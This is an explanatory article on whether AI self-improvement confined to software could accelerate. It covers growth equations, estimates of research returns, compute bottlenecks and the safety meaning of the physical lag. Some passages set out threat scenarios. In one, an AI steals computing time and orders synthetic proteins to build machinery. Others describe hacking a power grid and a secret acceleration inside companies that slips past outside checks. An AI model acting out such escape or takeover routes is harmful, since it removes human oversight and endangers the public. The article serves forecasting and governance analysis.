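# AI self-improvement confined to software, and what it means for safety

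## What it means for AI self-improvement to stay within software

AI self-improvement is the use of artificial intelligence (AI) to build better AI. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could then design an even better one, and people would soon fall far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion.

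Good thought the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Later writers questioned this, because a machine might find each improvement harder than the last until the process died away. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, illustrated the problem with a pile of uranium. The reaction grows if each neutron leads on average to more than one new neutron, and fades if it leads to fewer. In the first man-made pile to sustain a reaction, in Chicago in 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the pile's output doubled every two minutes. Enrico Fermi could calculate in advance when the reaction would become self-sustaining, but nobody can make a comparable calculation for AI.

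Another gap in Good's argument is that it covers designing machines but not building them. If every better AI needs a new kind of chip, it has to wait for a factory. In Yudkowsky's fastest scenario, the AI avoids this wait by rewriting its own software, or by buying or stealing time on existing computers, and so improves "without the need to build new chip factories first". This is the basic picture of self-improvement confined to software.

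### The work of building AI

AI companies call the process recursive self-improvement, but according to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), some use the phrase for any help that AI gives in improving AI, while others reserve it for AI that does the whole job unsupervised. Programmers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next, which fits the first definition, but nothing has yet met the second.

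Most of the distance between the two lies in AI research and development (AI R&D), the work of making AI systems better. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides this work between the two main jobs at a leading AI company. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret odd results and decide which ideas deserve scarce computing time. Research engineers write the code for experiments, watch for crashes, fix bugs, collect data and build the simulated environments in which models practise. Outside AI R&D, the company does ordinary business such as raising money, hiring, renting chips and keeping them running.

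AI took over parts of the engineering first. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite figures from Anthropic. AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. In March 2026 AI did 1% of the company's R&D work with people giving only broad oversight, and by August it did 26%. Chan and colleagues expect AI R&D to be among the first kinds of work that AI takes over completely, because nearly all of it happens on computers, much of it has a clear measure of success, and AI companies have better data on their own workflows than on anyone else's.

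### Software, chips and effective compute

An AI system can get better because its makers used more computing power or because they used it more cleverly. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report from the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) illustrate the first route with two early OpenAI language models. GPT-3 was essentially GPT-2 scaled up, with more data and far more compute (the chips and calculations used to train and run AI). GPT-2 mostly produced incoherent text, while GPT-3 could hold a conversation, translate and write working code. A developer that wants more compute can buy more chips or wait for engineers to design better ones.

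Software is everything other than hardware, including the structure of the model, the procedure that trains it, the choice and cleaning of data, and the surrounding programs that let a model browse the web or work in a team with other models. Software progress means improvement from these sources with the stock of chips held fixed. For example, Eth and Davidson report that better image recognition algorithms cut the computing power needed to run a system at a given accuracy to one-eighteenth of its 2012 level by 2017.

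Researchers put both routes on one scale with a quantity called effective compute. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, defines it as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. Suppose a company trains a model with 100 units of compute. A year later, better data and algorithms would let it match that model with 10 units, so the efficiency gain is 10. If it uses 100 units again, its effective compute is 10 × 100 = 1,000. The new model is about as good as one that would have taken 1,000 units by the old methods, even though the company has bought no new chips. If it had also doubled its chips, its effective compute would be 10 × 200 = 2,000. Researchers measure this growth in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so going from 100 to 1,000 is one order of magnitude.

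Effective compute measures input, so a tenfold rise does not make a model ten times as clever. Estimates of its growth are also uncertain. Epoch AI's best guess is that software multiplies effective compute by about 10 a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. Better data may account for much of this growth, and for more of it than new algorithms do. Some of the gain also depends on scale. In one comparison that Epoch AI cites, the transformer (the design behind today's language models) was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in a small training run, and 26 times as efficient in a run thirty times larger. Part of the measured software progress may therefore have appeared only because the number of chips was growing too, and a company with a fixed stock of chips might not get that part.

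### Three loops, at three speeds

Effective compute depends roughly on how efficient the software is, how much each chip can do, and how many chips there are. AI could work on any of these. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of Forethought (2025), distinguishes three feedback loops, one for each.

In the software loop, AI improves AI software, and the improved AI works on the next improvement, without any need to build hardware. Chan and colleagues note that a company can use a better system in its own research almost immediately, although training a large new model from scratch can still take three months or more. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips, existing factories make them, and the new chips run more AI. A round takes longer because even a finished design takes months to manufacture, and the chips must then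 be installed in a data centre. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more factories, along with the machines and power supplies those factories need. One round currently takes years because it requires construction.

Forethought roughly estimates that, before reaching its limits, the software loop could increase effective compute by about 13 orders of magnitude (a factor of ten trillion), the chip technology loop by about 6 (a factor of a million), and the chip production loop by about 5 (a factor of a hundred thousand). If these figures are roughly right, the software loop, which is the fastest, also has the most room to grow.

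These figures are guesses, and the software figure is the least certain. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) later gave a range for software of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, counting from the point at which AI can do all AI research. They equate this with 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace, assuming effective compute has been growing about tenfold a year. At the bottom of that range, software has no more room to improve than chip technology. Davidson explained on the forum LessWrong that the range came from asking various people how far efficiency might exceed the human brain's, then having others review the answers. Davidson called the results "especially speculative" and agreed that a wider range would be fair.

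The difference in speed is more certain than any of these totals, because it follows from what each loop has to build. But even a fast loop can fade instead of producing an explosion, if the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than AI's ability to find them.

### Three things "limited to software" can mean

People who call AI progress "limited to software" may be making any of three claims. These are easy to confuse, and evidence for one often has little bearing on the other two.

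The claim can mean that algorithms keep improving while the stock of hardware stays fixed. Eth and Davidson assume this to find out whether the software loop could sustain itself without hardware improvements. They point out that in reality hardware will probably keep improving too.

Staying within software can mean that the self-improvement loop produces an AI that is excellent at code, mathematics or hacking but mediocre at everything else. Some experts at the Georgetown workshop thought it self-evident that an AI good enough to do AI research would be good at most things. Others thought it would stay narrow until someone paid to collect data from each new field. Toner and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to sample efficiency, which is how little data a system needs to learn an unfamiliar task.

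Staying within software can also mean that physical effects come late. In this sense, the world outside the data centre changes slowly however capable the AI is. Chan and colleagues give three reasons: scientific experiments take time to run, specialised materials need supply chains, and regulators have to be satisfied.

In a speculative but coherent scenario that Yudkowsky described in 2013, an AI needs no new chips, but its skills and effects extend beyond software. It first improves itself on existing computers. It then works out how proteins fold and emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, some of which promised delivery within 72 hours. It reaches the physical world within days, using the proteins to start building molecular machinery.

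An AI's skills can be limited to digital work even when its developer keeps adding chips and its physical effects come quickly. Suppose a company buys more chips every year and ends up with a model that is excellent at code but very bad at guiding a robot arm. Someone could use the model to break into the computers that run a power grid and black out a city the same evening.

An AI's effects on the physical world can also come late when its supply of chips keeps growing. Suppose such an AI understands biology as well as any biologist and designs a good vaccine in an afternoon. People still have to test, manufacture and ship the vaccine, then inject it into one person at a time.

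Clumsy robots are some evidence that AI's skills are limited to digital work, but almost no evidence about whether algorithms can keep improving on the chips that companies already own. Similarly, showing that the software loop would soon fade does not show that the AI systems it produced would be harmless.

### Two readings of the physical lag

Few people dispute that AI is improving faster at digital tasks than in robotics, manufacturing and laboratory work, where machines have to learn from slow and expensive real-world trials. The delay in physical work is called the physical lag, and people disagree about what it means for safety.

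On one reading, the lag gives society time to respond. Toner and colleagues describe a case in which AI has largely automated the research inside AI companies but needs a lot of fresh data, or long trial and error, before it is much use elsewhere. They write that the resulting gap "could allow time for policy interventions or other societal responses". Chan and colleagues also accept that AI could become superhuman in narrow fields such as hacking and mathematics long before it does so generally. Until robots can do the work, AI depends on people who could stop making its chips, keeping its power on and replacing its failed parts.

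On the other reading, the lag concentrates the danger in a few places and makes it harder to see. Factories and robots are slow to build and hard to hide, because they need land, permits, suppliers and thousands of workers. A software loop needs only a data centre that is already running and a company willing to keep it running. Toner and colleagues consider it possible that an enormous acceleration would happen in secret inside AI companies, with little for outsiders to see until the resulting systems start to act in the world. Reporting rules offer limited help so far. Chan and colleagues find that existing rules either cover companies' internal use of AI for research poorly or do not specify what to report. Eth and Davidson also observe that most proposals for governing AI are built around hardware, for instance by requiring safety tests above a set amount of training compute, and that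 rapid software progress would soon make such measures out of date.

The lag may also favour attackers, because a virus copies itself while a vaccine has to be manufactured, and AI might speed up design but not manufacturing. A company or state that pulled far ahead in software alone might also escape the checks that now restrain it. According to Chan and colleagues, those checks work only while no one can vastly out-think and out-execute everyone else.

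The lag is real on both readings. They differ on how far the software loop can run before it needs more chips, how much damage code can do by itself, and whether the people who control the chips and electricity would notice in time to use that control.

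## The Forethought model: can better software alone keep progress accelerating?

Eth and Davidson tested whether the software loop would speed up or fade by comparing how fast AI software had been improving with how fast the number of researchers had been growing. They concluded that software was probably improving faster. If that stayed true once AI did all the research, they argued, progress would keep accelerating even with a fixed stock of chips. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues restated the argument as a short equation, which makes it easier to see the conditions for continued acceleration.

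### The growth equation

The equation comes from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

- A is software quality. Software with twice the A might do the same work with half the computing power.
- dA/dt is the speed at which A rises.
- E is effective research labour, meaning the amount of research that people or machines are doing.
- λ (lambda) describes what happens when more researchers work at the same time. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Below 1 they get in each other's way, for instance by duplicating work.
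- β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 1, a team of fixed size adds the same amount to A every year, which is a smaller and smaller percentage of what is already there.

In an ordinary industry, E grows only when the industry hires more researchers. Chan and colleagues note that farming, drug development and computer hardware have all needed many more researchers just to keep progress at the same rate.

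Full automation changes this, because AI can then do the research that improves AI. If a company halves the computing power its AI needs, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so doubling A doubles E. Other improvements make each AI more capable without reducing the computing power it needs. Chan and colleagues assume that these also raise E in proportion to A, although they call the assumption "potentially questionable".

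The AI workforce would be large from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments a language model reads and writes). In one set of tests, AI agents used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers, or 2 million to 200 million if we allow for a factor of ten either way. This assumes that an AI as good as an expert researcher would need no more computing power to run than today's systems.

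If E is proportional to A, the equation becomes:

dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β)

where c is a constant. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, c × A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, the exponent is positive, and growth gets faster as software gets better. If λ is smaller than β, growth gets slower. The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research effort, so the loop speeds up when r is above 1.

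The parameter r is the number of times software quality doubles when research effort doubles. If r is 1.5, doubling research effort leads to one and a half doublings of software quality. That means one and a half doublings of the AI workforce, which is more than the single doubling of effort that started the loop.

### A worked example

Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes r about 1.39. They got both values by averaging estimates for three fields of AI from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Because λ exceeds β by 0.39, each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes about 76% (1/1.31) as long as the one before.

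Chan and colleagues use 4.5 months for the first doubling, a recent estimate of how long better software takes to double training efficiency. Progress becomes ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine. The nine doublings would take about 17 months in total. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

If λ is halved to 0.70 and everything else stays the same, r is 0.69. The loop then fades, with each doubling taking about 24% longer than the last.

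| Doubling of software quality | Months needed if r = 1.39 | Months needed if r = 0.69 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2nd | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 6.9 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 10.6 |
| 9th | 0.5 | 25.1 |
| All nine together | 17 | 111 |

Nine doublings would take about three and a half years at a constant pace, but they take more than nine years in the fading loop. By the end, AI software is about 500 times better than at the start but is improving at only a seventh of the original rate, even though AI is still doing all the research.

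The 17-month figure is less well supported than the claim that progress would accelerate. Whether progress speeds up depends on r, but how quickly it does so depends on the gap between λ and β. If λ were 0.6 and r were still 1.39, progress would take about three years to become ten times as fast. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, so each researcher becomes more productive as more are added. Ho and Whitfill themselves call a value above 1 unrealistic. They say the data are too limited to estimate either exponent reliably on its own, and hope that the ratio is more reliable.

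### How solid are the estimates of r?

To estimate r, researchers need to know how much research went in and how much the software improved, both of which are hard to measure. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* notes that frequent measurements of software progress are rare. Computer chess has them because programs have played each other for decades and have ratings. For computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models, Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of improvement, so they assumed that progress had been steady.

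They measured research effort by counting the papers published in each field every year, then used Bayesian statistics to find which values of r fitted the data. Their central estimates ran from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90% credible interval, which has a 90% chance of containing the true value if the model is right, was 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. The intervals for the other two fields were 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so they include both values at which the loop fades and values at which it runs away.

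Counting papers also misses ideas that cross from one field to another. For example, language models use residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network. Computer vision research contributed a lot to these connections, but a count of language papers leaves it out.

Ho and Whitfill therefore tried another method, using OpenAI's staff and computing power. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and spending on compute about 3.7-fold. If each is weighted by its share of the research budget, total research inputs grew about 3.2-fold a year, while software efficiency grew about threefold. That puts r at about 0.96, just below the threshold. This method, by contrast, leaves out academic research that OpenAI drew on. Academic research has probably grown more slowly, so including it would raise r again.

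Chan and colleagues warn that all these estimates may be too high, because part of the measured software progress depended on the growing number of chips. Each jump in scale also gave researchers new easy improvements to find, which they would not get if the number of chips were fixed. A shortage of chips for experiments could lower r further, and one simple correction for it brings all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates below 1.

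Other omissions could lead the model to underestimate acceleration. Most estimates cover only the main training run and ignore later improvements, such as those from further training or better tools. The equation also treats a smarter researcher as equivalent to some number of ordinary ones, but Chan and colleagues point out that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius. If so, gains in capability contribute more to progress than the equation implies.

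### How much progress could fit into a year?

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden try to correct for these problems one at a time. They start from an estimate for computer vision and adjust it for what would change once AI does all the research.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate from computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better software makes AI more capable as well as cheaper (×2) | 2.8 |
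| Add improvements made after the main training run (×1.45) | 4 |
| Chips for experiments stop growing | 3 |
| Researchers get no new, larger scales of hardware to exploit (×9/16) | 1.7 |
| Easy ideas run out between now and 2030 (−0.5) | 1.2 |

Some of these steps are based on data. The 9/16 comes from two measurements of image recognition. Epoch AI found that efficiency doubled every 9 months. OpenAI tracked the compute needed to reach one fixed level of performance, which removes the benefit of larger scale, and found a doubling time of 16 months. The doubling for capability is a compromise between small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity. Without that doubling, r is about 0.6 and the loop fades. Davidson and Houlden allow for this by giving r a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with about a 60% chance that it starts above 1.

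Their simulation begins when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much labour, but they expect software progress to become only 2 to 32 times as fast at first, with a median of 8, because the company has no more chips for experiments than before. r then shrinks steadily as software approaches the limit of what those chips allow. If r starts at its median of 1.2, progress speeds up at first, then begins to slow after about a sixth of the doublings needed to reach that limit.

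Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times with different values. They put the chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into one year at about 60%, and the chance of fitting in more than ten years at about 20%. For comparison, three years passed between GPT-2 and the first version of ChatGPT, and another three between that and OpenAI's reasoning model o3. They attribute half of recent progress to software, so software alone would have to make six years' worth of software progress to match three years of overall progress.

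The 60% figure includes cases with no runaway loop, so it is not the chance of one. If r is exactly 1, progress never accelerates after the initial jump. But if that jump makes software progress eight times as fast, the company gets eight years of software progress in a year, which counts as four years of overall progress. Fitting more than three years of overall progress into one therefore depends heavily on the initial jump. Fitting in more than ten usually also requires high returns and a distant limit.

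The jump may be smaller if weaker AI systems have already found the easy improvements by the time full automation arrives. Davidson and Houlden tested a version with gradual automation and got a similar overall result. They assume that nobody pauses to understand the new systems, make them safe or check the legal risks, so a company that did any of this would progress more slowly than the model predicts. They call the model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and trust its results to one significant figure at most.

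### Why the length of each round matters

In the worked example, the twentieth doubling of software quality would take less than a day. All the doublings, no matter how many, would fit within about 19 months, at which point software quality would become infinite. Nobody expects this to happen. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and that chip speed is limited.

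Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by Toby Ord, traces the problem to the assumption that AI improves continuously. The loop actually runs in rounds, because the company must build and test a new system before that system can start work on its successor. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time.

If every round takes at least three months, a company can complete at most four in a year. Each round can produce a very large improvement, but a finite number of finite improvements never adds up to infinity. Runaway growth, in which the curve becomes vertical at some date, requires rounds to shorten towards zero fast enough that infinitely many fit into a finite time. Rounds of 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on all fit into two years, but with rounds of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total time grows without limit and the curve never becomes vertical.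 Ord proves that this holds however much each round adds.

Rounds vary widely in length. An AI can rewrite the program that gives it tools and instructions in seconds, while a better pretraining method (pretraining is the long first stage of training a language model) takes months to develop and use. Ord expects the quick loops to run out of improvements soon if the underlying model stays the same. Ord also expects each loop to have a minimum time per round. Growth would then speed up while AI was shortening the rounds, continue at a fast but steady percentage rate once they could get no shorter, and then level off.

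Long training runs therefore make a vertical curve unlikely, but progress could still be very fast. Suppose each round takes three months and makes the software ten times as efficient. After a year, it would be 10,000 times as efficient. If software has recently been improving about tenfold a year, that is four years of progress in one. Progress could even keep accelerating if each round brought a bigger gain than the last.

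Companies may also find ways around the delay. Eth and Davidson argue that more efficient training would shorten the runs. Chan and colleagues suggest improving the same model repeatedly after its main training run, though they say nobody knows how far this could go.

Burtsev (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*. Burtsev divides the extra research productivity that comes from better AI by the rate at which further progress gets harder. If the result is above 1, a small improvement grows from one development cycle to the next. If it is 2, for example, the effect can at most double each cycle, and only a shorter cycle, not more researchers or chips, can make it grow faster than that.

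Under both models, it is harder to tell from a graph whether a runaway has begun. In Burtsev's model, a company can cross the threshold before anyone notices an acceleration, and a company with enough money and staff can make rapid progress without crossing it. Ord's example is an AI measure that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If that pattern continues, the curve never becomes vertical, even though the growth looks explosive. Ord suggests that governments could require companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining.

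### When people still do part of the research

The calculations so far start from an AI that can do all the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when the loop could sustain its own acceleration while people still do some of the work. They hold the number of researchers and the stock of chips fixed, and multiply three quantities:

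- how much more efficient software becomes when research effort rises
- how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes when software becomes more efficient

Each quantity is an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1%. If the product of the three is more than 1, an improvement in software leads to a larger improvement in the next round, and progress accelerates by itself.

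Cunningham and colleagues put numbers on this using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into a single score. Past data suggest that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. They also estimate that software efficiency and research effort both roughly tripled each year, so doubling efficiency requires roughly doubling research effort. For the loop to sustain itself, a gain of 4.5 points therefore has to double research effort, or raise it by roughly 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

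The actual gain per point seems to be lower. The score rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) and Claude Opus 4.8. Early in that period, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% a point. A gain of 15% a point would have made them about nine times as productive.

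Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is probably too high. Engineers are only one input to research, so making them four times as productive does not make research four times as fast. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and they believe the gain per point has been rising.

The 15% threshold is also uncertain. It assumes that software efficiency triples each year, an estimate that covers only pretraining. With Epoch AI's estimate of tenfold a year for all software progress, the threshold drops to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to AI coding grew 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are now growing much faster than threefold a year, the threshold goes back up. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that a self-sustaining acceleration has probably not begun but could begin in the near future.

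An acceleration could also be short. Suppose training a model involves two steps that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced the computing power for that step to zero, training would still need half as much as before. Progress would be very fast for a while and then stall, unless AI also learned to improve the other step.

The condition for acceleration covers only the skills that help AI improve its own algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues think these skills are more likely to accelerate before the broader ones the rest of the economy relies on, because their results are easier to check. The loop could therefore sustain itself even if AI stayed narrow, as some experts at the Georgetown workshop expected.

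## The Whitfill and Wu study: does AI research need ever more computing power?

A company that has automated its research could run millions of AI researchers, but they would have to share a fixed number of chips to test their ideas. If extra researchers add little without extra chips, the company faces a compute bottleneck. Davidson and Houlden allowed for this by lowering r, the returns to research effort, from 4 to 3. The true effect could be much larger, in which case the software loop would fade no matter how good the AI researchers were.

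*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) is a first attempt to measure the compute bottleneck with data from AI companies. Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers, and which one applies depends on whether researchers need a certain amount of computing power or a certain number of experiments close in size to the company's largest models.

### How labour and chips combine

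Both sides of the dispute use a standard formula from economics, the constant-elasticity production function:

Y = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

- Y is output, which here means the pace of software progress.
- K is the compute available for experiments.
- L is research labour, from people or AI.
- α (alpha) is the weight on compute.
- ρ (rho) describes how well one input can stand in for the other.

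If ρ is above 0, the inputs are substitutes, and enough of one makes up for a shortage of the other, as when a household can heat with either gas or electricity. If ρ is below 0, they are complements, and a shortage of one caps output. Bicycle frames and wheels are the extreme case, because extra wheels are useless once every frame has two. At ρ = 0, output has no cap, but extra labour alone brings smaller and smaller gains.

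Tom Davidson works through the formula in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), with equal weights (α = 0.5) and compute fixed at K = 1. Suppose ρ is −0.2 and the company multiplies its research labour by 100. Since 100^−0.2 is about 0.4, output is (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4)^−5, so progress becomes about six times as fast. As labour grows without limit, L^−0.2 approaches zero and output approaches 0.5^−5, or 32, so adding researchers can't make progress more than 32 times as fast on the same chips.

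The ceiling is very sensitive to ρ. This table gives the pace of progress as a multiple of the starting pace, with chips fixed and equal weights:

| ρ | 100 times the labour | 100,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 3.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 6.0 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 7.7 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 10 | 316 | none |

According to Davidson, economists' estimates of ρ for other industries run from −1.2 to −0.15, which would cap the speed-up in progress at somewhere between about 2 and 100 times. Critics at Epoch AI pointed to an estimate for American manufacturing by Oberfield and Raval (2014) that corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. If AI research worked like that, progress could speed up less than sixfold, and would then slow as ideas got harder to find.

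### Inferring the answer from what companies bought

Whitfill and Wu looked at AI companies because washing machine factories are a poor guide to AI research. They used the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which equals 1/(1 − ρ). Compute and labour are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

Whitfill and Wu first worked out what each case means for a fully automated loop. If σ is above 1, growth explodes when r is above 1, as in the simple model. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's share of the research budget has to exceed 1. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, so growth can explode only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. If ideas did get easier to find, human researchers could set off an explosion without AI, which they find "fairly implausible".

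The middle case underlies the correction that pushed all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r below 1. OpenAI's 2024 budget included $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, so compute made up 59% of the total. A fuller count gave about 75%. Ho and Whitfill used about two-thirds, which leaves one-third for labour and so divides r by three.

σ is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. To estimate it, Whitfill and Wu used the fact that compute has become far cheaper relative to researchers' wages. Companies should have responded by buying much more compute per employee if compute can easily replace labour, and little more if it cannot.

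The data cover OpenAI from 2016, DeepMind from 2014, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. Staff numbers come from the business database PitchBook, which does not separate researchers from product or operations staff. Wages come partly from financial statements, which cover DeepMind up to 2023 and OpenAI for 2016 to 2018. Whitfill and Wu filled the gaps with job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. They used rental rates for the chips each company was probably using in each year as the price of compute.

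Companies do not publish how much compute they use for research. The news outlet The Information reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024. Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year, and call the result their coarsest variable.

They then estimated σ in two ways, one counting raw compute and the other counting near-frontier experiments. They calculated the number of these experiments by dividing research compute by the company's training compute. If training runs grow tenfold, a researcher needs ten times as much compute to run the same number of near-frontier experiments. The table shows the estimates of σ, with standard errors (a measure of their imprecision) in brackets.

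| Data used | σ, counting raw compute | σ, counting near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |

A σ of 2.58 makes compute and labour strong substitutes, so the loop could run on a fixed stock of chips if r were high enough. The model does not allow a negative σ, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, research needs researchers and experiments in fixed proportions, so a million extra AI researchers would add nothing without more near-frontier experiments.

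### Why the answer reverses

In both versions, wages made up a shrinking share of research spending. The versions differ in whether what companies bought instead was getting cheaper or more expensive.

Each calculation was getting cheaper. When a company spends a growing share of its budget on the input that is getting cheaper, it is replacing the other input with it, so the formula implies that the two are substitutes. Near-frontier experiments, however, were getting more expensive, because the largest models grew faster than the price of computing fell. For example, if the price of a calculation halves while the largest model comes to need eight times as many calculations, a full-scale experiment costs four times as much. If a company spends a growing share of its budget on these experiments even as their price rises, it presumably cannot do without them, so the formula implies that the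 inputs are complements.

Whitfill and Wu give one reason to doubt the raw-compute version. If it were right, accounting for the size of training runs should not change the estimate of σ, but it changes the estimate completely. This does not show that the other version is right, however. Its estimate depends more on the one-third ratio, because fixing research compute at a third of training compute means that every company could run the same number of near-frontier experiments in every year. Whitfill and Wu warn that if the real ratio varied a lot, this estimate "could be badly wrong".

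The sample is also very small: 27 data points, each for one company in one year, with 11 from DeepMind. With only four companies, even the standard errors are unreliable. The raw-compute result also depends on how the price of compute is calculated. Whitfill and Wu describe all their checks as qualitatively similar, but the 0.89 in the last row is below 1, which indicates complements. Even so, with equal weights it implies a ceiling of roughly 300 times the starting pace, which would hardly constrain the early part of an explosion.

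All the data come from a period when people did the research, and the analysis counts every employee as identical. The results therefore cannot show what would happen if labour became thousands of times more plentiful or much cleverer. The study is too weak to supply a value of σ for a forecast, but it is more useful for identifying the source of the disagreement, which is largely whether AI researchers would need experiments near the scale of the largest models.

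### Reasons to expect a weak bottleneck

Davidson, writing a few months before Whitfill and Wu's paper, argued that compute would probably not hold the loop back until its late stages. One reason is that when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Both inputs then double, which doubles output in the production function whatever the value of ρ.

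The reply is that experiments on models of a given ability may stop being informative as the best models improve. With a fixed stock of chips, better algorithms do not increase the number of near-frontier experiments that can be run, because they make the experiments and the largest training runs more efficient by the same factor.

Davidson answers that AI researchers might learn what they need from much smaller experiments, as people already do to some extent. If a researcher can predict how a method will work at full scale from a test one-thousandth of the size, the same chips can run a thousand times as many tests. But Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage does not change whether the loop runs away. For that, AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from smaller and smaller tests.

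Some ideas may be hard to evaluate in small experiments. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) describes research by a University of Chicago team, which found that the algorithmic improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate. The transformer, whose advantage over an older design grew with scale, fits that pattern. A researcher with little compute might test an idea like that, see a modest gain and drop it.

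Davidson also notes that over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell. If those experiments were the bottleneck, progress in algorithms should have slowed. This is a good argument against a σ of exactly zero, because fewer experiments would then have meant less research, no matter how many people the companies hired. It is weaker against a milder bottleneck. It also assumes that progress did not slow, and Ho and Whitfill consider the evidence for steady progress "quite weak".

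Another of Davidson's reasons is that economists' estimates measure the effect of adding workers, whereas AI researchers would also become smarter and faster. The forecasters Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one, and the median guess was six times faster. If that is right, talent can make up for a lot of missing compute. But eight guesses about the range of human ability are weak evidence about machines far outside that range. Cunningham and colleagues also leave open the possibility that AI capability and compute for experiments are strong complements, in which case smarter researchers would soon be waiting for results too.

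Davidson also argues that bottlenecks ease with time. A factory that suddenly gets twice as many workers cannot use them well at first, but over the years it reorganises around them. The economist Chad Jones has suggested that this explains why ρ looks close to 0 over long periods. Fast-thinking AI might reorganise research in days or weeks. That assumes research can be done with much less compute, and Davidson lists several possible ways, only one of which has to work: designing experiments better, stopping bad ones early, improving the programs around a model, or having AI generate training data.

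Finally, Davidson finds the low ceilings hard to believe, because they imply that if trillions of superintelligent researchers joined a company tomorrow, it would make progress only about six times as fast. Davidson considers any ceiling below 10 implausible and is doubtful about anything below 30, which puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. This judgement is based partly on conversations with AI researchers, and Davidson accepts that a sceptic could still say that the ceiling is low.

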